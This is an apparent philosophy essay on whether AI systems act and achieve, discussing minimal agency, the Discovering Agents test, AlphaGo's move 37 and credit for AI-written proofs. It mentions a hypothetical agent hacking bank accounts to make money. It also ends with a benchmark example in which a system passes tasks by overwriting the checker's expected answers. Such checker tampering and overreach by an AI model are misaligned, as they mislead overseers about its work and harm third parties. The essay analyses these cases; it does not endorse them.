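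The second condition, which is the hardest to state exactly, is that the system itself changes some condition of its interaction with its environment. Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. The rates of change of S and E each depend on both S and E, which doesn't make either one the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore add a third relation, Δp = H(S), in which the system's own state changes p, one of the conditions under which the two interact. This relation need hold only for a limited time. A diver and a man who slips off a cliff fall in almost the same way, but the diver's muscles put him into free fall. They rejected the simpler idea that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings.

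A thermostat arguably meets the second condition, since it changes the flow of heat into the room, but it fails the other two. Barandiaran and colleagues observe that what belongs to a clock "as a clock" depends on somebody's interest in telling the time. Similarly, what belongs to a thermostat depends on somebody's interest in keeping warm. They also argue that not every individual can depend on an observer in this way, because each observer would then need another observer to draw its boundary, without end. Living cells avoid this regress because they build and repair themselves, including the membrane that encloses them. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from such self-maintaining cells up to human autonomy.

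Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions for agency do not mention being alive, so a machine that built and maintained itself might meet them. The company behind a popular chatbot pays for its electricity and repairs its servers, even though the chatbot could be said to maintain itself indirectly by giving good answers that bring in the money. In this respect the chatbot is like the kitten, which stays warm because of what its mother does.

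### A test with mice and thermostats

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Saying that the rock is trying to stop the water would fit everything it does, so they argue that we must also consider what a thing would do in different circumstances. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, which means it is not an agent under their definition.

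Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The chance of this is

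pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

If the mouse chooses left, its chance is only 0.3. Suppose somebody starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, so that q = 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25. The mouse's rule for choosing depends on what its choices lead to, so it is an agent.

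Similar experiments can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The experimenters must also check that the adjustment stops when the mouse's choice has no effects at all. This check distinguishes the mouse from something like a pond, which freezes when the weather turns cold but would do so whatever its freezing led to.

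Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built on such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, given five assumptions. One is that every agent always makes the best choice available, which is untrue of people and probably of mice. Another is that no two agents share the same goal. If a human and a robot do, the procedure wrongly identifies them as a single agent.

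The method can still reveal aims that designers have missed. Some researchers proposed rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, hoping to remove any incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that the model may be based on past users' behavior. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the system's choices. By their test, such a system influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

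We can run the same test on a thermostat set to 20 degrees. Its rule is to switch the heater on below 20 degrees and off above it, so at 17 degrees the heater comes on and warms the room. Now an electrician replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room whenever it runs. At 17 degrees the thermostat switches the unit on and keeps it running as the room gets colder. At 25 degrees, when cooling would help, the thermostat leaves the unit off. The best rule is now the reverse of the old one, but the thermostat will follow the old one for as long as it works, so by itself it is not an agent.

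But Kenton and colleagues point out that designers who knew about the cooling unit would probably have made a different thermostat. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* does adapt, so they count that larger system as an agent.

### Where the adapting happens

If the thermostat is part of an agent only when we include its designers, the agency seems to be theirs. They knew what heaters do and chose a rule to suit, and the thermostat follows it. The performance can still be attributable to the thermostat, since a drifting sensor is a fault in the device whoever chose the rule.

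The design process can also be automatic, however. Suppose a second company trains a heating controller by trial and error in a simulated house and then fixes its rule permanently. If the simulated heater had cooled the rooms, the training program would have produced the opposite rule, even if no engineer had noticed. A third company sells a controller that keeps learning in the customer's home. It tries turning the unit on and off, and keeps doing whatever brings the room closer to 20 degrees. Engineers adapt the first company's controller, an automatic process adapts the second's before it is sold, and the third's adapts itself.

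Kenton and colleagues put most products of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, with the second controller. They count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because the policy no longer changes. The program that ran past the coin is an example, since training could have adapted it to varied coin positions, but it could not adapt once training ended. Some animal behaviour is similar. A greylag goose that has begun to roll a stray egg back to her nest will often complete the movement even if somebody takes the egg away. The movement evolved because it usually retrieves the egg, and the goose does not adjust it when the egg is gone.

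Even the third controller did not choose to aim for 20 degrees. It works out the means for itself, but its objective is still derived in the sense described in the previous section. "The machine's own agency" could therefore refer to where the adapting happens or to where the aim came from, which are separate questions. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Self-modification alone does not seem to be enough, since the third controller's makers decided both that it would rewrite its rule and what goal the rewriting would serve.

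The verdict depends on how detailed the model of the system is, as well as on where the system's boundary is drawn. In one common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses what to do and a "critic" predicts how much reward each option will bring. In a detailed model of this design, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, an actor that aims to follow the critic's predictions and a critic that aims to predict accurately. In a coarser model of the same system, they find one agent, which aims at reward. They accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes.

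### Do present-day AI systems act?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He thinks that those that search ahead with a model of their environment can also act for reasons. Such a system chooses a move because of where its model predicts the move will lead, whereas a system without a model repeats what has earned reward before. This comes close to the standard theory, with the model in place of beliefs and the reward in place of desires. A chess program that looks several moves ahead would also meet Butlin's condition for acting for reasons.

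*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also includes the ability to predict results in its definition of "functional agency", which it adapts from *Discovering Agents*. The system must generate actions towards a given objective and represent how actions relate to outcomes. Because the objective is "given", it may come from someone else.

Most AI agents now in use consist of a language model, some tools and a program that lets the model take one step after another. Their behaviour can adapt to a change in what their actions do, even though the model's weights usually stay fixed during the work. If a command that used to save files now deletes them, a capable coding agent that reads a warning about this, or sees its first file disappear, will usually try something else. The fixed weights may make these systems seem to fail the test in *Discovering Agents*, like other frozen policies, even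 though they can adapt in this way.

The coding agent seems to pass the test for changes that it can detect while it works. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because it is easy to tell them that their actions have new consequences. If telling counts for humans, it should count for language models too. One could object that the agent's policy is the whole fixed rule that turns text into output, and that the warning was just another input to it. But we could describe a person the same way, as a body that obeys fixed physical laws and takes in a warning as another input. The agent will still make the same mistake next time if it keeps no memory of the task, and any lasting improvement will then have to come from its developers.

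Minimal agency is harder to apply consistently because people interpret it differently. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) combine its condition of normativity with Floridi and Sanders's three guidelines. They find that systems trained on labelled examples respond to inputs but have limited autonomy, that reinforcement learning adds adaptability, and that large models satisfy all four conditions most fully. By contrast, Fourie reports that Barandiaran and L. S. Almendros concluded in 2025 that current language models are not agents.

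The two verdicts differ largely because they rest on different versions of normativity. Wissuchek and Zschech require only that specific goals guide the behaviour, and they say that users initially define a model's goals. The original condition requires the norm to come from the system's own organisation. Even a thermostat meets the looser version, so meeting it cannot support the claim that a language model is an agent in the sense that a bacterium is.

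Another approach is to rate a system's agency on several dimensions instead of asking whether it is an agent. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) describes the five that the philosopher Leonard Dung uses: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A chess program plans very well but has very little efficacy, because it can change only the position on the board. An AI agent with access to a company's email may plan less deeply but can do far more damage. These ratings help people decide how closely to supervise a system, but they don't establish how high it must score before its behaviour counts as action. Intentionality, which means acting for reasons, also brings back the dispute about beliefs and desires.

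Fourie's typology, published in August 2026, classifies agency by kind rather than amount. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. An adult who makes a promise is an individual, moral, human agent, and a corporation that signs a contract is a collective, legal, non-human one. Fourie calls both conventional. The combinations he calls controversial are the two that would apply to a single AI system, one legal and one moral. He thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the high standard for moral agency, but suggests that legal agency may be worth considering as an addition to human responsibility. A legislature could grant legal agency for practical reasons without deciding whether the system acts in the philosophical sense.

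### Aims from outside

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) denies that AI systems have agency in any meaningful sense. He says agency requires one's own intention, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision, and responsibility. AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers build in. When they fail to serve their purpose, their makers modify them, as people do with tools. He also warns that describing them as agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy them.

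Some of these requirements are too strong. A toddler can act without being responsible. It is also doubtful that action requires a conscious decision, since Sosa counts his distracted driver's braking as intentional. The standard theory is compatible with determinism, because it requires beliefs and desires to cause an action but doesn't require them to leave the result open. And it is hard to maintain that no AI system represents its situation, since a chess program keeps a record of where the pieces are and uses it to choose its moves.

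Rehak's strongest claim is that the system's aims come from outside it. But people also act on aims they have received from others. A courier delivers a parcel because the office told her to, and the delivery is still her action. Rehak could answer that she has adopted the aim for a reason of her own, such as her wages, and that she could resign, whereas an AI system earns no wages and never took the job. This difference is real, but it shows that the system may have no stake in the aim. A system with no stake might still choose the means and carry them out.

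Rehak's warning about companies is sensible, but it doesn't depend on his view of agency. A firm is often responsible for harm its courier causes at work, and we can hold the firm responsible without denying that the courier acts.

In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues propose reserving "agent" and "agency" for human beings and using separate concepts for what computers contribute. They think only this does justice both to human responsibility and to the moral significance of what computers do. They list eight candidates for responsibility when an AI system harms someone, from the users and managers to the people who unknowingly supplied the training data. Their proposal would discourage people from blaming the system when it is hard to tell which humans are responsible. Taken literally, however, it would also deny agency to a dog that fetches a ball. If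 the terms were widened to include dogs and bacteria, we would again have to ask whether they include machines.

### Can an optimising system respond to norms?

In February 2026, Sarma published a more ambitious argument, which is meant to hold however capable AI systems become. It begins with the idea that agents differ from instruments in being able to respond to norms. We can put a rule such as "never print this word" on a list. A norm such as "do not assert things without evidence" also applies in situations that nobody thought to list. To be governed by norms, a system must satisfy two conditions:

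- It treats some boundaries as absolute and does not trade them for other benefits.
- It can stop because it detects a threat to such a boundary, even if continuing has the highest expected value.

In Sarma's example, an aircraft's instruments give contradictory readings in a storm. The autopilot continues to calculate the best course from them, but a human pilot becomes alarmed and stops because continuing would be wrong. Sarma argues that this alarm can't be another calculation. A system that is going wrong can't be trusted to calculate that it is going wrong, so it would need a second system to check it, a third to check the second, and so on. The alarm must interrupt the calculation from outside, as a watchdog timer resets a frozen computer.

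The second half of the argument concerns training. Developers train many language models using human ratings combined into a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, a system that maximises the score will give up accuracy whenever pleasing the user instead earns 101. It also can't stop in the required sense, because stopping is just another option with a score. Sarma concludes that no optimising system can be an agent, and that further training can't remove flattery and invented citations, because they follow from the design.

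This argument works only if maximising an objective determines *every* change of state in the system. That is doubtful for a finished language model, because the score shaped its weights during training but the model does not normally use the score when it answers a question. The program that ran past the coin missed its reward, which a system that always maximised reward would not have done. Sarma makes a similar point in defence of human agency. Natural selection favoured fitness, but it produced creatures that follow their own dispositions and do not calculate how to maximise fitness. If this reply works for humans, it should also be available for trained models.

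A system that maximises a score can also obey absolute limits. A chess program never moves a rook diagonally, however high the move would score, because it lists the legal moves first and scores only those. Sarma replies to such cases that hard constraints are management from outside, and that no finite list can capture a norm. The second point is fair, since the rules of chess are a finite list. But the first depends on where we draw the system's boundary, as the verdict on the thermostat did, and the rules of movement are as much a part of the chess program as the scoring is. Sarma leaves open whether a system that combined optimisation with other components could qualify.

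The evidence from failures is also weaker than it looks, because people flatter one another and invent facts too. Sarma says that people have the capacity to stop but fail to use it. But similar failures can't show that people have this capacity and machines lack it unless we already know how each works inside.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that AI systems never act. A cat that jumps onto a table acts, though it probably treats no boundary as absolute. Sarma reaches the stronger conclusion by treating responsiveness to norms as part of agency. That may be the right requirement for an agent that others can hold to account, but it is too demanding for action.

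### The premises that decide the matter

People who agree about how AI systems work can still disagree about whether those systems act. Rehak agrees with Wissuchek and Zschech that the goals of current systems come mostly from humans, but they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether an agent must have aims of its own. Anyone who accepts that requirement should deny that current AI systems are agents, unless they regard unplanned objectives, such as running to the right, as the system's own.

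We need to distinguish a system that finds its own means from one that only carries out a choice somebody else has made. If a user tells an AI agent to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, nobody chose the hacking in advance. The system selected it from many possible steps, apparently because of what it would lead to, and would have done something else if the accounts had been empty. It seems reasonable to call that an action in a thin sense, which doesn't imply that the system cared about the money, understood that hacking is wrong or could answer for it. People who think that beliefs and desires require consciousness will reject even the thin sense, and the system's behaviour is unlikely to change their minds.

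The table applies the accounts to an ordinary thermostat, a chess program that searches ahead by fixed rules, and an AI agent whose weights stay fixed while it works. Several entries are inferred from an account's conditions rather than stated by its proponents.

| What agency requires | Thermostat | Chess program | Present-day AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires that cause behaviour in the right way | No, unless a sensor reading can be a belief | Disputed, since it represents only the game | Disputed, since it uses information flexibly but may lack a mind |
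| Behaviour that the intentional stance predicts well | Yes, but trivially | Yes, within the game | Yes, if we attribute the right aims |
| Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability | Interactive only | Interactive, and autonomous if it calculates during its opponent's turn | All three, if learning within a task counts |
| Individuality, asymmetry and a norm of its own | No | No | No |
| A policy that adapts to what actions do, in the device alone | No | Only if someone gives it the new rules | Yes, for changes it detects during a task |
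| The same, with design or training included | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A profile of five dimensions | Very low on all | High on planning, low on efficacy | High on several, with intentionality in dispute |
| An intention of its own and a conscious decision | No | No | No, according to Rehak |
| Absolute boundaries and the ability to stop for them | No | It has fixed limits but no grasp of norms | No, according to Sarma, though a key premise is doubtful |

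## Can a machine achieve something?

An AI agent that picks its own means may act in a thin sense, but most actions, such as opening a door, are not achievements. "Achievement" is the strongest credit people give for a success, because it implies that the performer did something hard and did it well. Programs now win games and prove theorems that would make a person famous, and philosophers disagree about whether the programs have achieved anything.

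### A difficult process and its product

The most influential recent theory of achievement comes from Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015). Bradford gives a short version in *Featured Philosop-her*, a series of online profiles. An achievement is a difficult process that competently brings about a product. The requirements of difficulty and competence exclude processes such as an acorn's growth into an oak, which has a product but is not an achievement. The product can be worthless. Climbing Everest is a great achievement even though being at the top has no value in itself.

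Difficulty depends on the person. Tying shoelaces is trivial for most adults but an achievement for Jim, Bradford's example of a man with one arm. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, explains that Bradford measures difficulty purely by effort. She rejects complexity as a measure because chatting in one's native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead for two minutes is simple but hard. She counts only effort above a certain intensity, because otherwise a very mild exertion could outrank an hour of agony by lasting long enough.

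The competence requirement rules out flukes such as a lottery win. Bradford requires the performer to have enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring about the result. Building a robot takes more of these than tying a shoe. The process doesn't have to be one that would usually succeed, because a runner who narrowly beats a strong field has achieved something even if she was likely to lose. Bradford would accept other ways of describing a proper grasp of what one is doing. But any version that requires knowledge conflicts with Sosa's theory, which explains knowledge as a kind of achievement, because knowledge and achievement would then each have to be understood in terms of the other.

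Bradford explains the value of achievement through perfectionism, the view that exercising characteristically human capacities is good in itself. Difficult activity exercises the will and competent activity exercises reason, so every achievement has some value, whatever it produces.

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. In *Artificial achievements* (2023), the philosopher Kieval argues that this victory has the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's account, and that the achievement belongs directly to AlphaGo.

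AlphaGo's victory easily fits the outline of Bradford's account of achievement. The product was the won match, and the process was the choice of moves that led to it. Bradford requires the process to be an agent's activity, which an acorn's growth is not. AlphaGo looked ahead from each position and chose its moves because of where they would lead, so it meets Patrick Butlin's undemanding conditions for acting for reasons.

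There is also a good case that AlphaGo was competent. It estimated how likely each position was to end in a win, and its estimates were good enough to beat one of the best players in the world. If those estimates count as beliefs, AlphaGo had many accurate beliefs about how its moves would produce the result. Kieval also stresses that such systems often succeed through novel and insightful processes that their designers can't follow, which makes it harder to credit the designers with the insight.

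Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, doubts that AlphaGo achieves anything, because he finds it implausible that the program has the beliefs and desires it would need to act on reasons and so cause a win competently. But he prefers to explain competence by an agent's capacities and dispositions, as Sosa does, rather than by justified true beliefs. AlphaGo has a disposition to win at Go, so on that account the only remaining doubt is whether it is an agent at all. People who think that agency requires a mind will share that doubt.

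### Did AlphaGo find it hard?

Difficulty is a bigger obstacle. Karlan says that Go is, if anything, the easiest thing in the world for AlphaGo, which can play millions of games in the time a person takes to play tens or hundreds. That shows the program is fast, not that Go is easy for it. If a child needed a million games to learn what her sister learned in a thousand, we would say she found Go very hard, however quickly she played. AlphaGo also lost a game to Lee Sedol.

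None of this is effort in Bradford's sense, though. She treats effort as a basic notion that needs no definition, but von Kriegstein notices that she sometimes describes it as overcoming an inner resistance, which AlphaGo presumably didn't have. He objects that people in a state of flow can exert enormous effort without forcing themselves, so perhaps resistance isn't essential to effort.

The amount of computation a machine does is a poor measure of its effort. According to The Ringer (2018), DeepMind's later program AlphaZero examined far fewer positions per move than Stockfish, a conventional chess program, yet AlphaZero beat it. If computation were effort, Stockfish would deserve more credit than AlphaZero for winning the same game, and a program could increase its achievement by doing unnecessary calculations between moves.

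So by Bradford's measure, AlphaGo's victory was probably not an achievement. But that measure also gives odd results for people. Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, describes a virtuoso who practises a very difficult violin piece for months and then plays it with ease. By Bradford's measure, the performance is no achievement for him, though it would be for most violinists. Bradford could respond that his real achievement was the years of training. Hirji replies that if the violinist injured his wrist before the concert, he would have done all the training but achieved less than if he had played.

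Hirji's other main example adapts a story by Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William has schooling and freedom and writes classics, while Judith, burdened with chores and forced into marriage, writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If we measure achievement by effort, Judith's may well be greater, and she would have achieved less in a fairer society that let her write better poems. Hirji accepts that Judith's struggle was an achievement of will, but thinks injustice kept her from a creative one.

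Critics have suggested several replacements for effort. Von Kriegstein, as Hirji reports, recognises a second kind of difficulty, which depends on how likely an adult of average abilities would be to fail. Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, measures difficulty by the effort an average competitor would need. This has the advantage that a writer can't improve her achievement by injecting chilli extract under her skin before she starts an essay. Hirji drops the difficulty requirement and asks whether a performance tests the limit of one of the performer's valuable capacities, which may be intellectual, creative or physical.

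| What the performance needs | A one-armed man ties his shoes | A virtuoso plays with ease | AlphaGo beats Sedol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great effort by the performer (Bradford) | Yes | No | No, unless computation is effort |
| A high chance that an average adult would fail (von Kriegstein's second kind of difficulty) | No | Yes | Yes |
| A task that would cost competitors great effort (Dunkle) | Depends who the competitors are | Yes | Yes, if the competitors are human players |
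| A test of the performer's limits (Hirji) | Probably | Yes | Perhaps |

AlphaGo does best on the two measures based on other performers. But to adapt an example from Karlan, a fighter jet that outruns the sprinter Usain Bolt also does something very difficult by the standard of the average adult. The jet doesn't achieve anything, because it only goes where the pilot points it. Difficulty for other people can make a success more impressive, but only if we have another reason to regard the performer as an agent.

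Hirji's measure depends on how close AlphaGo came to its own limits. The program lost one of its five games against Sedol, so he seems to have pushed it close to them. A later program that could beat every human champion without risk of losing would achieve less by doing so, just as running a mile is no great feat for a marathon runner. This measure seems a better guide to how much credit a program deserves than the amount of computation it used. But Hirji has human capacities in mind, and it is unclear whether the capacities she values include a talent for Go without the other abilities that go with human reason.

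### Achievements that may be worth nothing

Kieval argues that his conclusion poses a challenge for Bradford, who thinks all achievements are valuable because they exercise distinctively human capacities. If a machine without those capacities can achieve something, then some achievements may lack this value.

Bradford could avoid the problem by insisting on effort, which would exclude AlphaGo. She could also extend her account of value to other beings. Karlan points out that perfectionists think we should develop capacities characteristic of human beings, and these need not be unique to us. If aliens turned out to have a rational will, exercising ours would be no less valuable. By the same reasoning, a machine with a rational will might have achievements as valuable as ours. AlphaGo has something like reason in one narrow field, but nothing much like a will.

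It is also hard to see whom the achievement would benefit. Dunkle is interested in how achievements make the achiever's own life go better. As far as anyone can tell, AlphaGo has no life that could go well or badly, so it did not benefit from winning.

Sharadin (2023), in *Coopting Artificial Achievement*, is more optimistic and expects AI achievements to create a great deal of public value, meaning goods that everyone can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. For example, any number of laboratories can use a published protein structure. This is a reason to welcome what AI systems produce, but it doesn't answer Kieval's challenge, because the structure would be just as useful if somebody had found it by luck.

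### Trained or built?

Pavese distinguishes between skills, habits and instincts, and proposes a test for credit that doesn't depend on effort alone: a success is fully creditable to an agent only if it comes from the active exercise of a competence that the agent acquired. A zebra finch may sing as beautifully as an opera singer, but it sings by instinct, so the individual bird gets no credit. Pavese quotes Dretske, who compares crediting someone with intelligence for blinking at a threat to calling a sprinkler system intelligent for putting out a fire that would have destroyed it.

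Her proposal combines historical credit, for acquiring a competence, with exercise credit, for using it well on a particular occasion. If two pianists have practised equally hard and one plays better at the concert, they deserve the same historical credit, but the better performer deserves more credit overall.

Whether AlphaGo deserves historical credit depends on whether training is a way of acquiring a skill or of being built. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from playing against itself. AlphaZero received only the rules of chess and then played itself millions of times, which sounds like practice. The Ringer described it as essentially reinventing the history of the game.

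But before training, AlphaGo was only a network of arbitrary numbers, with no player who wanted to improve. Engineers designed the exercises, and an algorithm adjusted the numbers after each batch of games. Pavese thinks people deserve credit for their skills because they worked for them, and on that view AlphaGo did not earn its skill.

AlphaGo's own wins and losses shaped its strategies. DeepMind's engineers did not choose them the way a cutler chooses what a knife's edge will be like, so the comparison with a knife is not quite fair. Like AlphaGo, babies do not set out to learn, and their parents supply most of the language they hear, but we still say that a child acquires speech. It seems best to say that AlphaGo acquired its competence without earning it. It therefore deserves more historical credit than the finch and less than Lee Sedol, who devoted much of his life to Go.

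A further problem is whether a performance can be an achievement if the ability behind it was copied. Karlan imagines SwamPerlman, a violinist who comes into existence in a swamp with all the abilities of a virtuoso and gives a flawless performance three seconds later. Karlan thinks this would be a real achievement, although SwamPerlman has never practised, but Pavese would have to deny him full credit.

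Companies often copy a trained model to another computer, and the copy can immediately do things it never practised. No violinist has come into existence already able to play. If the original and the copy produce the same proof, it would be silly to give the original more credit. We could instead credit the trained model that all the copies share, and count its training as part of their history. But then the credit goes to something that can be running in thousands of places at once, and our ways of honouring people don't fit that very well.

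Pavese's other condition is active exercise. A skilled performer can start by herself, adjust as she goes, and change what she does when her goal changes. AlphaGo adjusted to each of Sedol's moves, but DeepMind's staff started every game, and AlphaGo could only try to win. A human champion playing a nervous beginner can aim for a close and interesting game instead. Because AlphaGo couldn't change its goal, its competence was partly like a habit.

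A modern language model is more flexible, since it will look for a short proof or an elementary one if the user asks. Although it usually needs a prompt before it does anything, its behaviour differs from a reflex because it can respond to a request, and during a long task it chooses many steps that nobody prompted. By contrast, Pavese describes patients with a neurological condition who can still make the sign of the cross out of habit when they enter a church, but have lost the skill of doing it on request. By her standard, I think the model deserves a good deal of exercise credit, though less than a mathematician who also decided for herself to work on the problem.

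### Who deserves praise for move 37?

AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, astonished both him and the commentators. According to the Prindle Institute, the program played the move despite estimating that a human would play it only about once in 10,000 times. David Silver of DeepMind said that AlphaGo "really discovered this for itself, through its own process of introspection and analysis".

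"Introspection" is too strong a word, since nothing suggests that AlphaGo examined its own thoughts. But the low estimate shows that the program was not just copying the experts whose games it had studied. It had separate methods for predicting what people would play and judging what would win, and it followed the second. In Sosa's terms, the move looks apt because it was a good move that AlphaGo chose through its competence.

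A further question is whether the move was creative. Halina's *Insightful artificial intelligence* describes AlphaGo's style of play as novel, surprising and valuable. According to Karlan, Halina thinks programs like this have some of the properties we associate with creative intelligence, such as the ability to construct and evaluate possible scenarios, but lack others, such as the ability to do so in many different fields.

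*Can AlphaGo be apt subjects for Praise/Blame for "Move 37"?* (2023) asks who or what deserves praise for the move. It argues that the programmers can't deserve it, because they neither intended nor imagined the move. If the algorithm doesn't deserve praise either, then nobody and nothing deserves praise for an exciting move, which the paper treats as very hard to accept. It concludes that someone or something must deserve the praise, but leaves open who or what.

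Admiring a machine's performance doesn't show that the machine deserves praise, since people also admire sunsets and unusually perfect snowflakes, for which nobody deserves praise. Surprise isn't a good guide to merit either. A program with a bug may also surprise its makers, and a move that astonishes one audience may be familiar to another.

The claim about the programmers is also too hasty. A chess teacher can deserve some credit for a pupil's brilliant move, even one she would never have found, because she taught the pupil to look for such moves. DeepMind's programmers likewise set out to make something that could play better than they could, and they succeeded. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, deny that the programmers were responsible in any meaningful sense for AlphaGo's *specific* winning moves. That seems right, but the programmers can still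 deserve a lot of credit for AlphaGo. Move 37 is attributable to the program. Whether AlphaGo also deserves praise depends on whether there is any point in praising something that can't take pride in what it did.

### Credit for AI mathematics

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported the release that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

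The model therefore made progress on fewer than one problem in ten, but that doesn't mean its successes were lucky, because nobody guesses a long chain of valid steps. Mathematicians would have had to work very hard to find the same proofs, so the model has achieved a great deal by Dunkle's measure if we accept that it acts. It has achieved nothing by Bradford's measure unless it made an effort.

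The developers trained the model and selected the problems. They can claim credit for the major achievement of making a system that proves theorems, but their claim to any particular proof is much weaker. An engineer who can't follow an argument in number theory did not discover it, even if she wrote some of the code that trained the model.

The prompter's share of the credit depends on what they put in the prompt. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* argues that users should find it harder to earn full credit when working with AI takes less effort, skill or creativity, but they may be just as open to blame if they are reckless. Typing out a known problem and asking for a proof takes very little of these. Levent Alpöge did much more when he steered Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis. Choosing a good question deserves credit too, but if the problem is well known, most of that credit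 belongs to whoever first posed it.

Earlier mathematicians also proved the theorems that the model relies on and wrote the papers it learned from. Mathematicians usually cite the source of a theorem they use, and a model's manuscript can include the same citations. Giving credit is harder when the model uses a technique it picked up from hundreds of papers and names no source. But human mathematicians also use techniques without naming a source, and few could say where they learned every one. The case is different if the whole proof was already in print, as with the "solutions" that GPT-5 found to Erdős's problems.

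The contributors to each proof succeeded at different things. One person posed a good problem, others built the model, someone asked it the question, and the model found the proof. Dividing the credit into percentages would be a mistake, and Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio's argument that credit is not like a cake applies well here. Giving the model more credit for the proof doesn't reduce the credit due for choosing the problem well.

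Institutions have had to decide whose name goes on the result. Authorship usually means both having done the work and being answerable for it. The August 2026 paper on the zeta function separates the two, with Claude as author and two mathematicians responsible for communicating it. Academic journals have been reluctant to do this. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said in 2023 that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. That reason doesn't settle whether the AI found the argument, so a journal could follow the advice and still state in the paper that it did.

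Only persons can receive the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize for the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude could not, even if everyone agreed that it had supplied the key steps. A prize is partly a reward that the winner can enjoy or spend, and it makes sense to keep such rewards for people. But giving Alpöge the money would not show that he had found the key steps himself.

OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the day after publishing them because of a sign error. The error was in the model's work, as were the successful proofs, but the company had published the papers, so it had to withdraw them.

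### What is left for people to achieve

Danaher and Nyholm worry that as machines take over more work, good results will continue but fewer people will be able to claim them as achievements. They call this an achievement gap. It is the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap, in which an AI system does harm but no human meets the conditions for blame.

On one account, an achievement is judged by the value of the output, the agent's causal contribution, the effort or time the agent put in, and how voluntary it was. Automation tends to reduce the first three for the workers who remain. An Amazon warehouse worker may run all day along routes an algorithm has planned. The work is exhausting, but it gives him little chance to plan or invent anything. Supervisors keep more creative control, though even they may get results they could not have thought of.

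Vacek, in *AI and the gaps on the bright side of responsibility*, accepts that these gaps are a real concern but thinks people can fill them by extending ideas such as collective or vicarious responsibility. We already do something similar when a whole town celebrates its football team. This could let more people share the praise, but it wouldn't make the warehouse worker's job more interesting.

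Sedol felt the loss personally. When he retired from professional Go in 2019, he said that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan replies that being the best is valuable mostly because of the games that make someone the best, and only a little because of the ranking. Machines have been able to beat the best human chess players for decades, but more people play chess than ever. If AI tutors make today's feats easy, good players can attempt harder ones.

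Karlan is more worried that people will stop doing some things altogether. Before the program AlphaFold could predict protein structures, working one out took great skill, and universities paid biologists to do it because the results were useful. People could still learn to do it for its own sake, but there may be no one willing to pay them. The same could happen in mathematics. Finding a proof without help is just as much of an achievement even if a model could have found it in an afternoon. But learning to find proofs takes years, and if universities no longer need people for the results, that training may be open mainly to those who can afford it.

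## How can a test show that a success is the system's own?

It took a specialist to point out that GPT-5 had found its "solutions" to Erdős's problems in published papers. Most AI successes get far less scrutiny. Developers usually measure their systems on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a program marks automatically. The program checks only whether each output is right, not how the system arrived at it, so it would pass the thermometer jammed at 20 degrees if the room was at 20 degrees.

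Suppose a system passes 80 of 100 programming tasks. Its developers then discover that 30 of the tasks were in its training data, along with their solutions, and that it passed 29 of those. It passed 51 of the 70 fresh tasks, or 73%. The developers read the records of those 51 passes and find that the system got ten of them by tampering with the checker, for instance by overwriting the file of expected answers. It solved the other 41, which is 59% of the fresh tasks.

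| Result | What it counts | Whom it credits |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | Every pass | The system, but also the people who wrote the leaked solutions |
| 51 of 70 (73%) | Every pass on a fresh task | The system, though partly for getting round the checker |
| 41 of 70 (59%) | Fresh tasks solved as intended | The system, for programming |

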